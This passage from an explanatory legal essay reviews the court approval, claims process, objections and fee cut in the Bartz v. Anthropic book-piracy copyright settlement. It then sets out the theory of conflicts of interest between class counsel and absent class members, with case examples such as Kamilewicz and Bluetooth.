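Alsup took inactive status at the end of 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case. She held the fairness hearing on May 14, 2026, and approved the settlement on July 20 in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

In her finding on notice, the judge relied on the fact that for 99.5 percent of the listed books, the administrator had sent a letter or email to at least one potential owner without getting it back as undeliverable. She compared this with the 70 to 95 percent that the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, considers reasonable. Counted by people instead of books, the rate is lower. The administrator sent notice to 594,945 potential class members and got no bounce from 506,194 of them, or 85 percent. That is still inside the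 range, and an undelivered letter to one co-owner matters less if another co-owner files a claim.

She found that class counsel and the three class representatives met the first of the four criteria, adequate representation. All three representatives were authors or authors' companies. Alsup had noted that the absence of a publisher "might be a problem", but he thought authors and publishers had the same interest in stopping pirates. He expected any trouble to show up in claims and objections, and nobody objected to the representatives.

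To decide whether the parties had bargained at arm's length, the judge looked for signs of collusion and found none. The settlement has no reversion, which would return leftover money to the defendant, and no clear-sailing clause, in which a defendant promises not to contest the lawyers' fee. That left Anthropic free to object, and in December 2025 it told the court that $75 million in fees for lawyers outside class counsel was far too high, according to Law360's *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC*. Anthropic had no obvious financial gain from a cut, since the savings would stay in the fund.

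The judges assessed the $1.5 billion under the criterion of adequate relief. Copyright law lets a jury award damages within a range set by statute instead of proven losses. Here the range ran from $200 a book, if Anthropic had reasonably believed its copying was lawful, to $150,000 if the copying was willful. Both judges compared the settlement's $3,000 a book with $750, the minimum for ordinary infringement. Alsup added that $750 is also the most common award, relying on a study that class counsel had cited. The study covers copyright cases that plaintiffs won, most of which presumably didn't involve a pirate library. As with the *New York Times* settlement, the lawyers who wanted approval had supplied a benchmark that made the deal look better.

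Neither judge gave a figure for the chance of winning or the likely award. Dividing $1.5 billion by the number of listed books gives $3,109 each. If a jury would have awarded $10,000 a book, settling was the better choice whenever the chance of winning and keeping the verdict was below 31 percent, ignoring cost and delay. At $150,000 a book, the break-even chance falls to about 2 percent, but the verdict would have totaled $72 billion, and both judges doubted that so large an award would survive. At the $750 minimum, even a certain win would have been worth less than the settlement. Whether the settlement was adequate therefore depends much more on how much a jury would have awarded within this extremely wide range than on who would have won. That the settlement paid about four times the minimum is a weak reason to think it reasonable, but the judges also had good ones: a loss would have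 left the class with nothing, and appeals could have taken years.

The fourth criterion, fair treatment of class members relative to each other, was easy to meet in one respect because every book gets the same amount. Alsup accepted equal payments because Anthropic had pirated all the books alike. He called the division of each book's payment among its owners "largely collateral" to the case.

### What the 91 percent measures

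Martínez-Olguín called the class's response overwhelmingly favorable. By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 books, or 91.3 percent, far above the usual claims rate in a class action. Class members submitted 350 valid opt-outs on time, covering 1,802 books, or about 0.37 percent of the total.

This is evidence that the settlement process reached the people it was meant to reach, and several things made that easier. The payment was large enough to be worth an hour of paperwork. Every listed book had a copyright registration and a commercial identifier, so there were public records of who owned it, and more than 170 publishers supplied contact details. The settlement also drew over 800 articles and broadcasts in about a month. None of this would be true of a million people each owed $40 by a bank, and nothing in *Bartz* suggests that the same notice plan would get nine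 in ten of them to respond.

The rate also counts books, so a single owner can account for thousands of claimed titles. Bloomsbury alone has 14,087 titles in the settlement, nearly 3 percent of the list, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a publisher files for a title and the author never hears of the case, the book still counts as claimed. The share of authors who took part could therefore be much lower.

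About 40,000 books had been neither claimed nor opted out by the April count. Under the class notice, *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC Notice*, if no owner of a book does anything, nobody is paid for it and the owners still lose the right to sue over the claims the settlement resolves. At $3,109 a book, these books account for about $125 million, most of which should go to the owners who did claim.

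Opt-outs are a little more informative here than in the *Times* case, where 18 of 876,606 people opted out. In *Bartz*, 350 of the roughly 506,000 people who got notice did so, about thirty times the rate. People with a few thousand dollars at stake are evidently more willing to make a choice. Still, only a tiny minority opted out, and some of those who stayed may have had no lawyer willing to take one book's claim.

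### Objections and late opt-outs

The court received 54 objections or comments. Each objector got only a couple of minutes at the May hearing, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval*, but Martínez-Olguín addressed the objections at some length in her written order and overruled them all.

The most common complaint about the terms was that $1.5 billion was too little, given that the law allows up to $150,000 a book. She answered that the objectors had not realistically weighed the risks of trial, and that a verdict of many billions could itself run into constitutional limits. When one objector wanted her to order a trial, she replied that a judge can approve a settlement for everybody even if some class members are willing to gamble. That is a fair statement of the law, and people who wanted to take the risk could opt out.

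Many others complained that their books were missing from the list. The class covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office within set time limits, and some publishers had failed to register theirs. Macmillan admitted that this was largely its own mistake and promised to pay the affected authors what they would have received, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The judge answered that people outside the class have no standing to object, meaning they have no legal right to be heard on the settlement. They can still sue, because the settlement does not release their claims.

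The rule makes sense, because a person who loses nothing under a deal has little claim to block it. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors, observed that the most substantial objections had come from these people. But their freedom to sue may be worth much less than a place on the list. The registration deadlines in the class definition follow the conditions for claiming the fixed statutory sums, so an author whose publisher never registered the book could not claim those sums in a separate lawsuit.

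Objectors also argued that the notice reached too few people, steered them toward filing claims, hid the value of what they were giving up and left too little time. The judge pointed to the 99.5 percent figure, to the $200 to $150,000 range stated in the notice, and to the court's several rounds of edits to the text. The period was longer than the 35 days in the district's guidelines. Two people challenged the plan for dividing money between authors and publishers, saying that the special master would favor publishers and that the process left out authors' agents. She answered that the court had checked the special master, Theodore Cheng, for conflicts of interest. That adequately answers the objection about Cheng, but it doesn't address whether an author without a lawyer can argue effectively in a dispute with a large publisher.

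Some objectors wanted more than money, including the deletion of AI models and credit for sources in the models' output. The judge held that those requests went beyond the settlement and what the court could order under it, and noted that class members had kept their claims over output.

She then considered ten people who had tried to opt out after the deadline of February 9, 2026. A court can accept a late request for "excusable neglect", meaning a good enough reason for missing the deadline. She accepted two, from Castells and his aunt and co-author, Esquivel. Castells had never received the notice, heard of the case from Esquivel, and opted out a week late. Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, had not understood the notice and had suffered a stroke. She sent her opt-out form at the end of March.

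The judge refused the other eight. One was Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, who filed on June 30. The administrator had mailed him three notices, and none was returned, but only the first, in December, went out before the deadline. Delivery figures count him as successfully notified, as they would anyone who put the envelope aside, so they don't show how many people read the notice. Refusing him was still reasonable, because he had asked his publisher about the settlement in April and then waited more than two months to file.

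Opting out would not necessarily bring authors more money, either. In a separate suit by authors who opted out, Anthropic argues that a three-year time limit bars their claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

### The fee

The original notice told class members that their lawyers might ask for 25 percent of the fund, or $375 million, according to Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants*. Both the later requests and the award were below that amount.

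| Stage | Fee | Share of fund | Multiple of lodestar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request, December 2025 | $300 million | 20% | 9.32 |
| Revised request, March 2026 | $187.5 million | 12.5% | 6.92 |
| Award, July 2026 | $101.6 million | 6.8% | 3.75 |

Alsup criticized the first fee request days before he left, in *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He had appointed only two firms as class counsel, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser. The petition presented the $300 million as a fee to "Class Counsel", but the supporting declarations showed that $75 million of it would go mostly to three other firms, at about 11, 14 and 96 times the value of their hours. Two of them, Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak, had worked with the publishers. When Alsup asked in September whether anyone was paying lawyers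 for work on the case, class counsel answered that nobody would be paid except through a court award. They did not say that they planned to request one for the other firms.

Beyond overcharging, Alsup saw "a genuine danger" that class counsel had promised the outside firms large sums for persuading publishers and authors to stay in the settlement, which Anthropic could cancel if too many people opted out. He offered no proof, but ordered every firm to declare its fee-sharing agreements within a week. Martínez-Olguín later found no sign of collusion in the settlement itself, but refused the outside firms any fee for the reasons Alsup had given.

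She started her own calculation with the 22,490.6 hours class counsel had already worked and the 11,891 more they expected to work through February 2027. At rates of $550 to $2,250 an hour, this gave a total, called the lodestar, of $27.08 million. The Ninth Circuit normally starts with a fee of 25 percent of the fund, but warns that this can produce a windfall when the fund is enormous. She agreed that it would here, because the size of the fund reflected the number of books more than the hours worked. She therefore used the lodestar and multiplied it by 3.75 for the quality of the work, the result, the novelty of the issues and the risk of earning nothing.

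A third of the hours were forecasts of work to be done after preliminary approval, when most of the risk had passed. The order doesn't discuss how generous it was to apply the same 3.75 multiplier to those hours, which account for about $35 million of the award at the average rate. To protect the class against an inflated forecast, the judge held back 10 percent of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed. She can refuse to release some or all of it if they worked fewer hours than they predicted.

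The award left $198 million more in the fund than the first request would have, or about $450 for each claimed book. The size of the cut depended heavily on which judges had the case. In 2025 another judge in the same district awarded 20 percent of a $1.976 billion settlement with college athletes, close to $400 million, and chose not to check it against the lodestar. Class counsel told Martínez-Olguín that the multiplier there was 3.3 or 3.4, so the two awards look similar as multiples of the lodestar but very different as percentages of the settlement.

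She also cut the payments to the three class representatives from the $50,000 each had requested to $15,000 each. Authors Alliance calculated that $15,000 equals about five hours of the class lawyers' time at the hourly rate implied by their fee.

Edelson and Oppenheim & Zebrak filed a notice of appeal to the Ninth Circuit just before the August 19 deadline and said they would focus on the fee order (Cader, *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing*, 2026). Under the agreement, as interpreted in *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), an appeal about fees alone does not delay payments to class members.

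### Dividing and paying the money

Hershberger (2026) reported in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* that Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion into the fund by September 2026, and that the first installment would be about $2,203.56 a book after fees and expenses. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, put this at about 70 percent of each book's total, which implies a total of roughly $3,150 per book. That is slightly more than the $3,109 the fund held for each listed book before fees, partly because of interest and money from unclaimed books.

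The website scheduled the first payments for the week of November 23, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reported on November 28 that they had started to arrive. The last $450 million was due by September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market listing in November made it due within 30 days, according to *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), a report by Entangled Text, which sells writing software.

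Only books whose owners agreed on the split were eligible for the first round, and textbook authors have had the most trouble reaching agreement. Some report that publishers are claiming 85 to 100 percent of the payment, according to the Textbook and Academic Authors Association's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Next Steps* (2026). Owners who disagree are supposed to negotiate with each other first, but the association had seen little evidence that authors who tried this were succeeding. It was unclear even whom they should contact at the publisher.

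The association wrote to the court in late October after about three dozen claimants had asked it for help. Its letter describes a portal that lost people's changes, an email that gave authors 30 days to act although class counsel had said they had at least 60, and authors who no longer had their contracts and couldn't afford a lawyer. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) summarizes the letter and notes that the court had not ruled on these allegations. Three dozen is a small number in a class this size, and people who ask for help are not a random sample. But such complaints were foreseeable in September 2025, when the parties gave every other kind of author a default split and left this group to bargain book by book.

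Pressure has since had some effect. By late November, the association had reported that Macmillan had adjusted its claim on educational works to 50 percent.

The judges probably could not have set the split themselves, because it depends on thousands of private contracts that neither had read. But they could have given textbook authors their own lawyer for the negotiations. Class counsel represent both the author and the publisher in each dispute, and publishers as large as Macmillan have lawyers anyway. An author who cannot reach agreement has to ask for the special master, and nobody can appeal his decision.

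## Why lawyers and judges may fail absent class members: the theory

In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup suspected class counsel of buying other lawyers' support, but he had no proof. Legal scholars have had a general reason for that kind of suspicion since the 1980s, and it applies even when the lawyers are honest. It comes from economics, where an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. Agents have their own interests, so principals usually watch them and dismiss the bad ones, but absent class members do neither.

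John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, did the most to bring this idea to class actions. In *Exploding the class action agency costs myth*, Gilles quotes his remark that the plaintiffs' attorney is more "an independent entrepreneur" than an agent of the client. The idea became central to the field after Macey and Miller's *The Plaintiffs' Attorney's Role in Class Action and Derivative Litigation* (1991, reprinted in 1997), which argued that clients do not supervise these lawyers, who act largely in their own interest.

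The bank example shows why class members don't supervise their lawyers. If one of the million customers spent ten hours studying the case and raised the settlement from $12 million to $15 million, that customer would gain $3, before attorneys' fees are deducted. Class counsel, who gets a quarter of the fund, stands to earn about $3 million and makes nearly all the decisions.

The class representative is supposed to fill this gap. But class counsel usually finds the case first and then picks a representative from among its current or likely clients (Rubenstein 2006, *The Fairness Hearing*). The rules also discourage picking someone unusually able, because the representative's claim must be typical of the class.

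In 1995, Congress gave the investor with the largest loss in a securities class action first claim to lead the case and choose the lawyers. Choi, Fisch and Pritchard (2006) explain that Congress expected big institutions to bargain hard over fees and to stop class counsel from settling for too little. Rubenstein thought that institutions had become more active but that it was unclear how this had affected low settlements. This approach works only where somebody has a large stake, which no bank customer has.

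### When settling pays the lawyer better than winning

Suppose a class has an even chance of winning $60 million at trial, so its claim is worth $30 million on average. Class counsel will get 25 percent of whatever the class recovers, and trying the case would cost them $5 million. The defendant offers $12 million today, before counsel have done much work.

| | Class counsel, after costs | Class |
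|---|---|---|
| Go to trial (average result) | 25% × $30 million − $5 million = $2.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Settle today | 25% × $12 million = $3 million | $9 million |

Settling leaves class counsel $500,000 better off than going to trial would, but it leaves the class $13.5 million worse off. This happens because the lawyers pay the whole cost of a trial and keep only a quarter of the recovery. Any offer above $10 million is better for them than a trial, while the class needs $30 million to do as well as it would at trial.

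Percentage pay gives the lawyers a reason to ask for more, since a $20 million settlement would pay them $5 million. But it gives them no reason to turn down $12 million if the defendant refuses to move, and a defendant who can estimate the lawyers' costs knows roughly how little they would accept. Risk makes this worse, because at trial class counsel would end up either $10 million ahead or $5 million behind, and a small firm might accept a good deal less than $10 million to avoid that gamble.

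The lowest settlement the lawyers should accept rises as the case goes on. Once they have spent $4 million of the $5 million, a trial costs them only $1 million more and brings them $7.5 million on average, so they should refuse anything under $26 million. Judges usually ask how far a case has progressed because lawyers who have seen more evidence can value the claims better. A better reason is that lawyers who have already paid for most of the preparation save less by settling, so they are better placed to refuse a low offer.

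### The same case under lodestar pay

Now suppose the judge bases class counsel's fee on their hours instead. The lawyers bill $8 million for the $5 million of work because their hourly rate includes a profit, but they still get nothing if they lose.

- **Trial:** half of $8 million, minus $5 million in costs, is an average loss of $1 million.
- **Settling today:** they have hardly worked, so they earn almost nothing.
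- **Settling just before trial:** $4 million of work bills at $6.4 million, for a profit of $2.4 million.

Class counsel paid by the hour do best to prepare the case almost to the end and then settle, and the settlement amount doesn't affect their pay. If the fund is still $12 million, the class gets $5.6 million. Lawyers paid a percentage would have held out for $26 million at that point. A multiplier for risk can make a trial worthwhile for hourly lawyers, but it also raises their fee for settling, so they usually still prefer to settle.

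Lawyers on an hourly fee therefore tend to work too much and lawyers on a percentage too little. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Daniel Rubinfeld proposed a fix in 2003, which Paldor, Procaccia and Winter describe in *Preventing Class Action Sellouts*. The lawyer keeps the 25 percent fee, and an outside company covers 75 percent of the lawyer's costs, win or lose, in return for an upfront payment. In the example, class counsel would then bear only $1.25 million of the cost of trial and would refuse any settlement below $25 million, which is the value of the claim minus the full cost of trial. This result assumes that the lawyer's percentage is the same in a settlement as at trial, but in class actions the two sides can bargain over the percentage too.

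### Trading the class's money for fees

A defendant who wants to end a case cares about the total bill. Suppose the parties have provisionally agreed on $12 million, including $3 million for class counsel. If the defendant instead offers $11 million, including $5 million for class counsel, it saves $1 million and class counsel gains $2 million, but the class's share falls from $9 million to $6 million. Neither side has to mention the trade. Even if they agree on the class's relief before discussing the fee, both know during the first negotiation that the second is coming.

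The judge is supposed to catch this by examining the fee. Two contract terms make that harder. A clear-sailing clause removes the only opponent with the money and knowledge to argue that the fee is too high. Defendants reply that they want to know their maximum cost, which is legitimate, but they could get the same certainty from a common fund, in which any cut to the fee goes to the class.

Reversion does more damage. If unawarded fees go back to the defendant, neither the judge nor any class member has much reason to try to reduce them. Reversion of unclaimed money also inflates the figure the judge uses to assess the fee, as the unclaimed $38 million did in the claims-made version of the bank case.

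A judge could prevent most of this by fixing the fee percentage in advance and applying it only to money that class members actually receive. Paldor and colleagues accept that this would align the lawyer's interests with the class's, but object that cases differ too much for one rate. A quarter of the recovery is generous if the evidence is already public, but it may be too little to get anyone to file a case that needs years of investigation. Judges therefore adjust the rate to the work and the risk, relying mostly on information from class counsel.

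### The reverse auction

When a company's conduct affects a million people, several law firms often file competing suits on behalf of the same class, and the defendant can choose which of them to settle with. JD Supra's *Navigating the Grey Areas of Neutrality in Reverse Auctions* explains that the firm that signs a settlement earns the fee, while the others can only object and may go unpaid, so the firms compete by offering to settle for less. Coffee named this a "reverse auction".

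Competition between firms removes the minimum settlement from the earlier calculation. A lone firm would refuse anything under $10 million, because its fee would be less than the $2.5 million a trial is worth to it. A firm that expects a rival to settle next week has no prospect of a trial, because the rival's settlement will release its clients' claims along with everyone else's. It may as well take $6 million today, which pays the firm $1.5 million and leaves the class $4.5 million for a claim worth $30 million.

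The losing firms have a strong motive to fight the settlement, and they know the case. If a judge rejects the deal, their own suits can proceed. According to Rubenstein, trial lawyers paid for the appeal in *Amchem* because they hoped to take many of the asbestos cases to trial themselves. Such self-interest may protect a class better than goodwill does, but only when the rival firms think their own cases are worth more than the cost of fighting.

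### Sweetheart and blackmail settlements

*Sweetheart and Blackmail Settlements in Class Actions* (Hay and Rosenberg, 2000) examines two ways a settlement amount can be wrong. In a sweetheart settlement, class counsel settles good claims for less than they are worth to get a quick fee. In a blackmail settlement, class counsel uses a weak claim to extract money from a defendant who fears an enormous verdict.

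Suppose a claim has a 5 percent chance of winning $1 billion. The claim is worth $50 million on average, but a company with $800 million in assets might pay $100 million to remove a one-in-twenty chance of bankruptcy. Critics say certification creates this pressure because it turns many small risks into a single large one. The Federalist Society cites a Federal Judicial Center study in which nearly 90 percent of cases with a certified class settled. That figure is weak evidence that certification forces defendants to settle, since parties settle most lawsuits of every kind, including strong ones. Rubenstein notes that scholars have also questioned whether defendants are as frightened as critics say.

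Absent class members have little reason to object to a blackmail settlement, because it pays them more than their claims are worth. But if judges protect defendants by making certification harder, class counsel can no longer threaten a trial on behalf of everyone, and defendants can offer less for good claims too.

Howard Erichson, a law professor at Fordham, sees that loss of leverage as the main problem, rather than collusion, according to Mondaq's *Is There a Problem with Settlement Class Actions*. Lawyers who negotiate before certification cannot threaten to go to trial, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *Amchem*, so they cannot bargain for a fair price. This seems right for many cases, and it means that a settlement may be bad even when a judge finds no secret deals or suspicious clauses in the record.

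### Conflicts over dividing the money

A lawyer who gets 25 percent of the total earns the same however the class divides the rest, so nobody is bargaining for a fair split. The people who can threaten the settlement tend to do best. A class member with a $100,000 injury can hire a lawyer and opt out, and if enough people do, the defendant may cancel the deal. A person with a $100 loss, or an illness that hasn't appeared yet, can't make that threat. Coffee (1995) argued in *Class Wars* that mass injury settlements systematically disfavor identifiable groups of victims who lack proper representation. The healthy but exposed people in *Amchem* are an obvious example.

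Equal payments can also hurt absent class members. Suppose one person lost $100,000 and nine others lost $10,000 each, and the settlement pays everyone $12,000. The nine get more than they lost, but the tenth would do better to leave and sue alone. Once the largest claim is gone, the defendant has less to fear from the remaining members and will offer them less, so the rule for dividing the money affects the size of the settlement. Teitelbaum (2012), in *Allocation Rules and the Stability of Mass Tort Class Actions*, models this as a game in which plaintiffs with different losses first decide whether to stay in the class, and then the class and those who left settle or litigate.

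Separate lawsuits wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Coffee warned that people injured in mass disasters have little control over their lawyers even when they sue individually, because a lawyer with thousands of similar clients handles their cases in bulk.

### A hearing with no opponent

In an ordinary trial, the judge relies on the two sides to expose each other's weak points. Rubenstein describes how, at the fairness hearing, class counsel, who had insisted that the claims were strong, now has to explain how easily the class could lose, while the defendant, who had called the claims worthless, stresses the risk of a large verdict. Macey and Miller compared these hearings to "pep rallies" that the two sides run together.

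The difficulty is easy to state in symbols. Paldor and colleagues call a settlement harmful to the class if

(1 − f) × s < p × v × (1 − φ)

where *s* is the total settlement, *f* is the lawyers' share of it, *p* is the chance of winning, *v* is the award after a win, and *φ* is the share that the lawyers would deserve after a trial. In the running example, the left side is 0.75 × $12 million = $9 million, and the right side is 0.5 × $60 million × 0.75 = $22.5 million. The judge can read *s* and *f* in the agreement but has to get *p*, *v* and *φ* from the people who want approval.

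Even with honest estimates of *p* and *v*, a judge could still be misled about a settlement. Suppose class counsel persuades the judge that a trial would cost $21 million instead of $5 million. The lawyers would need 70 percent of an expected $30 million to cover that, leaving the class $9 million, so the settlement looks exactly as good as a trial. The defendant knows from its own legal bills that $21 million is far too high, but it has no reason to tell the judge.

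Rubenstein thinks judges are even less able to review the negotiations than the settlement amount. No neutral person attends the negotiations, except perhaps a mediator. Confidentiality rules generally prevent mediators from testifying, yet the parties can still cite a mediator's presence as a sign that they bargained hard. The nine hours of mediation in the *New York Times* case may have been spent in real argument, but a judge could not find out by asking the mediator.

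Judges also have their own reasons to approve settlements. A settlement takes a large case off the judge's list, while rejecting one may bring years of work, since the judge cannot rewrite the terms. Some judges helped broker the deal. These incentives do not prove how judges behave. Alsup withheld approval in *Bartz* when accepting the deal would have been easier, and judges face some pressure not to approve, since Lewis and colleagues found appeals courts more willing to reverse approvals. Later sections cover studies of what trial judges do.

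The parties also lose little when a judge rejects a settlement. If judges caught half of all harmful settlements, lawyers and defendants would still gain by proposing them, because half would go through and the parties could renegotiate the others.

Outsiders might supply the missing opposition, but most have reasons not to. Since 2005, defendants have had to send proposed settlements to state and federal officials, who have no duty to respond. *Take Notice* (Mullenix 2026), a review of work by Michael Solimine and Hailey Martin, reports their view that judges should give officials' objections extra weight but should not read silence as approval. Objectors' lawyers are usually paid from the settlement, so they get something if they improve it slightly and nothing from it if they defeat it. Their fees are also small. In a 1998 case against the insurer John Hancock, the judge awarded class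 counsel about $16.5 million and the objector's lawyer about $59,000.

### Proposals for restoring an opponent

Rubenstein's main remedy is to restore an adversary to the hearing by having the court appoint a "devil's advocate", a lawyer whose job is to attack the settlement. An advocate who thought the amount too low would argue that the claims were strong, and the defendant's lawyers would have to answer. An advocate who thought it too high would argue against class counsel. Each side would return to the position that it believed in, or that at least served its client, before the deal.

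An advocate assigned to argue against settlements would resemble the special guardian in *Mullane*, who took his objection to the Supreme Court. The cost would be small compared with the fees in a large case. Rubenstein worries that judges would start to ignore an advocate who objected to everything, and that an advocate attacking a good settlement would have to make frivolous arguments. The advocate would also need the defendant's documents to argue well, so the judge would have to order the parties to share them. When Rubenstein wrote, nobody had really tried the idea.

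He would have investigators who specialize in class actions, instead of judges, review the negotiations. He also considered a private seal of approval, like a film rating, but saw that it could hardly get started. Judges wouldn't trust the rating body until it had rejected some settlements, and once it had, lawyers would stop applying.

Macey and Miller had gone further and proposed selling the claim. Law firms or investors would bid for it early in the case, and the winner would pay the class and then run the lawsuit as its owner. In the example, a bidder could pay up to $25 million, the $30 million average award less $5 million in costs. With enough competition, the class would get nearly that much without waiting for a trial. But some claims are worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and few buyers could risk that much. Early in a case, bidders may also know too little about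 the evidence to offer a good price.

Paldor and colleagues propose a cheaper way to keep the threat of a buyer. Once the parties publish a settlement, any other lawyer could pay class counsel the agreed fee, cancel the deal and take the case to trial. A new lawyer who won would receive their total expenses multiplied by the ratio of the class's trial award to what it would have received under the settlement.

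1. The settlement gives the class $9 million and class counsel $3 million.
2. A new lawyer pays the $3 million and spends $5 million on the trial, $8 million in all.
3. A win brings $60 million, of which the class keeps $45 million, five times what it would have had.
4. The fee is 5 × $8 million = $40 million. The class pays $15 million of it, the normal 25 percent, and the defendant pays the other $25 million.
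5. With an even chance of winning, the new lawyer expects $20 million for an outlay of $8 million.

If the parties had settled for $30 million, the same arithmetic would give an expected fee of $12.5 million at a cost of $12.5 million, and nobody would step in. A defendant who foresees this has no reason to offer $12 million.

The proposal is clever because the outsider, unlike a court-appointed expert, risks money on being right. But the model assumes that lawyers are indifferent to risk and can work out the true odds. A real firm would be putting up $8 million with an even chance of losing all of it. It would also be attacking other class action lawyers it may need to work with on the next big case.

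### What critics of the model answer

Class action firms litigate repeatedly, so a defendant who has seen a firm settle cheaply will make it a low offer next time. In the running example, refusing $12 million and going to trial costs class counsel an average of $500,000. If the resulting reputation raised the firm's next settlement from $12 million to $16 million, the firm would earn an extra $1 million in fees, more than recovering the loss. Concern for reputation probably does restrain the larger firms. It has less effect on a firm that wants to win reverse auctions, because a reputation for being easy to deal with attracts defendants. Absent class members also can't avoid a firm with a bad reputation, because they don't choose the lawyer.

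A more basic objection is that the model compares the class's $9 million with the $22.5 million that a perfectly loyal lawyer would win, when without an entrepreneurial lawyer to bring the case the class would probably have nothing. A rule that cut fees until no lawyer profited from a low settlement might also prevent many good suits. That is a strong argument against drastic reforms, but it doesn't justify approving a $12 million offer if the judge could have got $20 million by refusing.

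The most radical reply, from Brian Fitzpatrick, Gilles and others, is that deterring wrongdoing matters more than paying class members. Almendares (2023) cites Fitzpatrick's 2010 article *Do Class Action Lawyers Make Too Little?* against the familiar complaint that class actions enrich lawyers. On this view, eight dollars makes little difference to a class member, but a company that expects to pay for its wrongs will commit fewer of them. If the bank gains $40 million from wrongful fees and expects to face a successful suit only half the time, it must pay $80 million in each successful suit before the scheme stops being profitable. The deterrent effect on the bank is the same whether customers or lawyers receive the money.

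This argument implies that the lawyers could keep the whole fund when each person lost very little. That is hard to reconcile with Rule 23, which lists adequate relief for the class among its criteria, or with the idea that a court may extinguish people's claims only if someone has represented their interests.

The deterrence argument also justifies less than its defenders sometimes suppose. It can justify a large fee out of a large payment, but not a sweetheart settlement, a reverse auction or the return of unclaimed money to the defendant, because in all three the defendant pays too little. The bank that took $40 million and settles for $12 million keeps $28 million however the $12 million is divided, so the settlement won't discourage it from doing the same thing again.

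## Settlements that went wrong: the case record

If the theory is right, some lawyers will settle for too little and some judges will approve the result, and appeals court opinions show that both have happened. These opinions usually set out the terms, the fee and what the trial judge knew, so a reader can follow how a settlement went wrong. In every case below that reached an appeals court, a trial judge had already approved the settlement or the fee.

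The same opinions are poor evidence of how often settlements fail. An appellate opinion exists only if somebody objects, loses and then appeals, and few classes include someone like Isaacson. A settlement that nobody appeals produces no such opinion, whether it was good or bad. Objectors also tend to appeal the settlements they expect to overturn, so counting reversals can't produce a failure rate.

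### A class action that cost its winners money

Dexter Kamilewicz, a homeowner in Maine, noticed a $91.33 "miscellaneous disbursement" on his 1994 mortgage statement. The charge was his share of the lawyers' fee in a class action that had brought him $2.19, according to the Seventh Circuit's *Kamilewicz v. Bank of Boston Corp.* (1996).

BancBoston Mortgage made borrowers keep a surplus in escrow, the account from which a lender pays property tax and insurance. The surplus belonged to the borrowers, and the company would have returned it when they paid off their mortgages. Lawyers sued in an Alabama state court on behalf of about 715,000 borrowers, and in 1993 the judge ruled that the practice broke the terms of the mortgages. The company then settled. It paid each borrower between nothing and $8.76 in interest and deducted class counsel's fee, more than $8 million in all, from the borrowers'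 escrow accounts. For most borrowers, the deduction was larger than the interest.

The fee was 5.32 percent of the balance in each account, which makes sense only if getting one's own money back early counts as a large gain. Class counsel had written in the notice that the fee would not exceed a third of the class's economic benefit. Kamilewicz would have had to gain at least $274 for that to be true of him. If the company released $300 of surplus to him, he would need more than 13 years at 5 percent interest to earn that much. A borrower early in a long mortgage could do so, and the defendants insisted that most class members gained overall. But they did not deny that many had lost money, or that the people who negotiated the deal knew this would happen and did not tell the class.

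Bank of Boston, a defendant, objected that the notice left out "substantial adverse effects" on class members, a warning defendants rarely give. Before it lost the 1993 ruling, the bank had also offered to pay $500,000 in fees itself and let borrowers keep their whole refund. The Alabama judge approved the notice anyway, held a two-day hearing in January 1994 and found both the settlement and the fee reasonable.

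Kamilewicz sued the lawyers and the bank in federal court in Chicago, and lost without a ruling on whether they had cheated him. Federal trial courts cannot review state court judgments, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the Alabama judgment had caused his financial loss. The panel conceded that the judgment "seems questionable on the surface", but only Alabama's courts or the U.S. Supreme Court could correct it. Alabama allowed three years to challenge a judgment as obtained by fraud.

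Five judges wanted the full court to rehear the case, slightly fewer than needed. Judge Frank Easterbrook, dissenting from the Seventh Circuit's refusal, argued that the borrowers were plaintiffs only in name, because their own lawyers had made a claim on their accounts and won it without their knowledge, in a state where most of them had never done business. Nine state attorneys general filed a brief protesting Alabama's treatment of their citizens.

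Easterbrook has the better argument on fairness. The drafters of the 1966 federal rule had relied on badly represented class members being able to protect themselves through a later lawsuit. In this case, that lawsuit was dismissed before any court considered its merits, and a borrower in Maine could contest an $89 loss only in an Alabama court. A 2005 statute has since moved many nationwide class actions into federal court, so a similar case would probably start there now, and a federal appeals court could review the approval directly.

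### The Bluetooth warning signs

Buyers of Bluetooth headsets sued Motorola, Plantronics and GN Netcom, alleging that the companies had failed to disclose a risk of hearing loss. In the settlement, the companies agreed to pay $100,000 to charities, up to $800,000 to class counsel and $12,000 to the class representatives, according to the court's opinion as reprinted in *Lawyer's fees in mass tort action questioned* (2011). The buyers would get no money, and the objectors considered the agreed changes to the companies' warnings trivial. The trial judge approved the settlement and the full fee. The Center for Class Action Fairness, a nonprofit that opposes settlements it thinks abusive, objected to the settlement and appealed its approval, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation*.

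The Ninth Circuit reversed in August 2011. Willamette Law Online's *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation* (2011) summarizes the holding that a trial judge has an independent duty to check that a settlement is reasonable and to guard against collusion. An explicit conspiracy is hard to prove, and the court did not require one. It told judges to look for indirect signs that class counsel had put their own pay first. There are three:

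1. Class counsel receive a disproportionate share of the settlement.
2. The defendant promises not to contest the fee (clear sailing).
3. Any part of the fee that the judge refuses to award goes back to the defendant instead of the class, an arrangement that lawyers call a "kicker".

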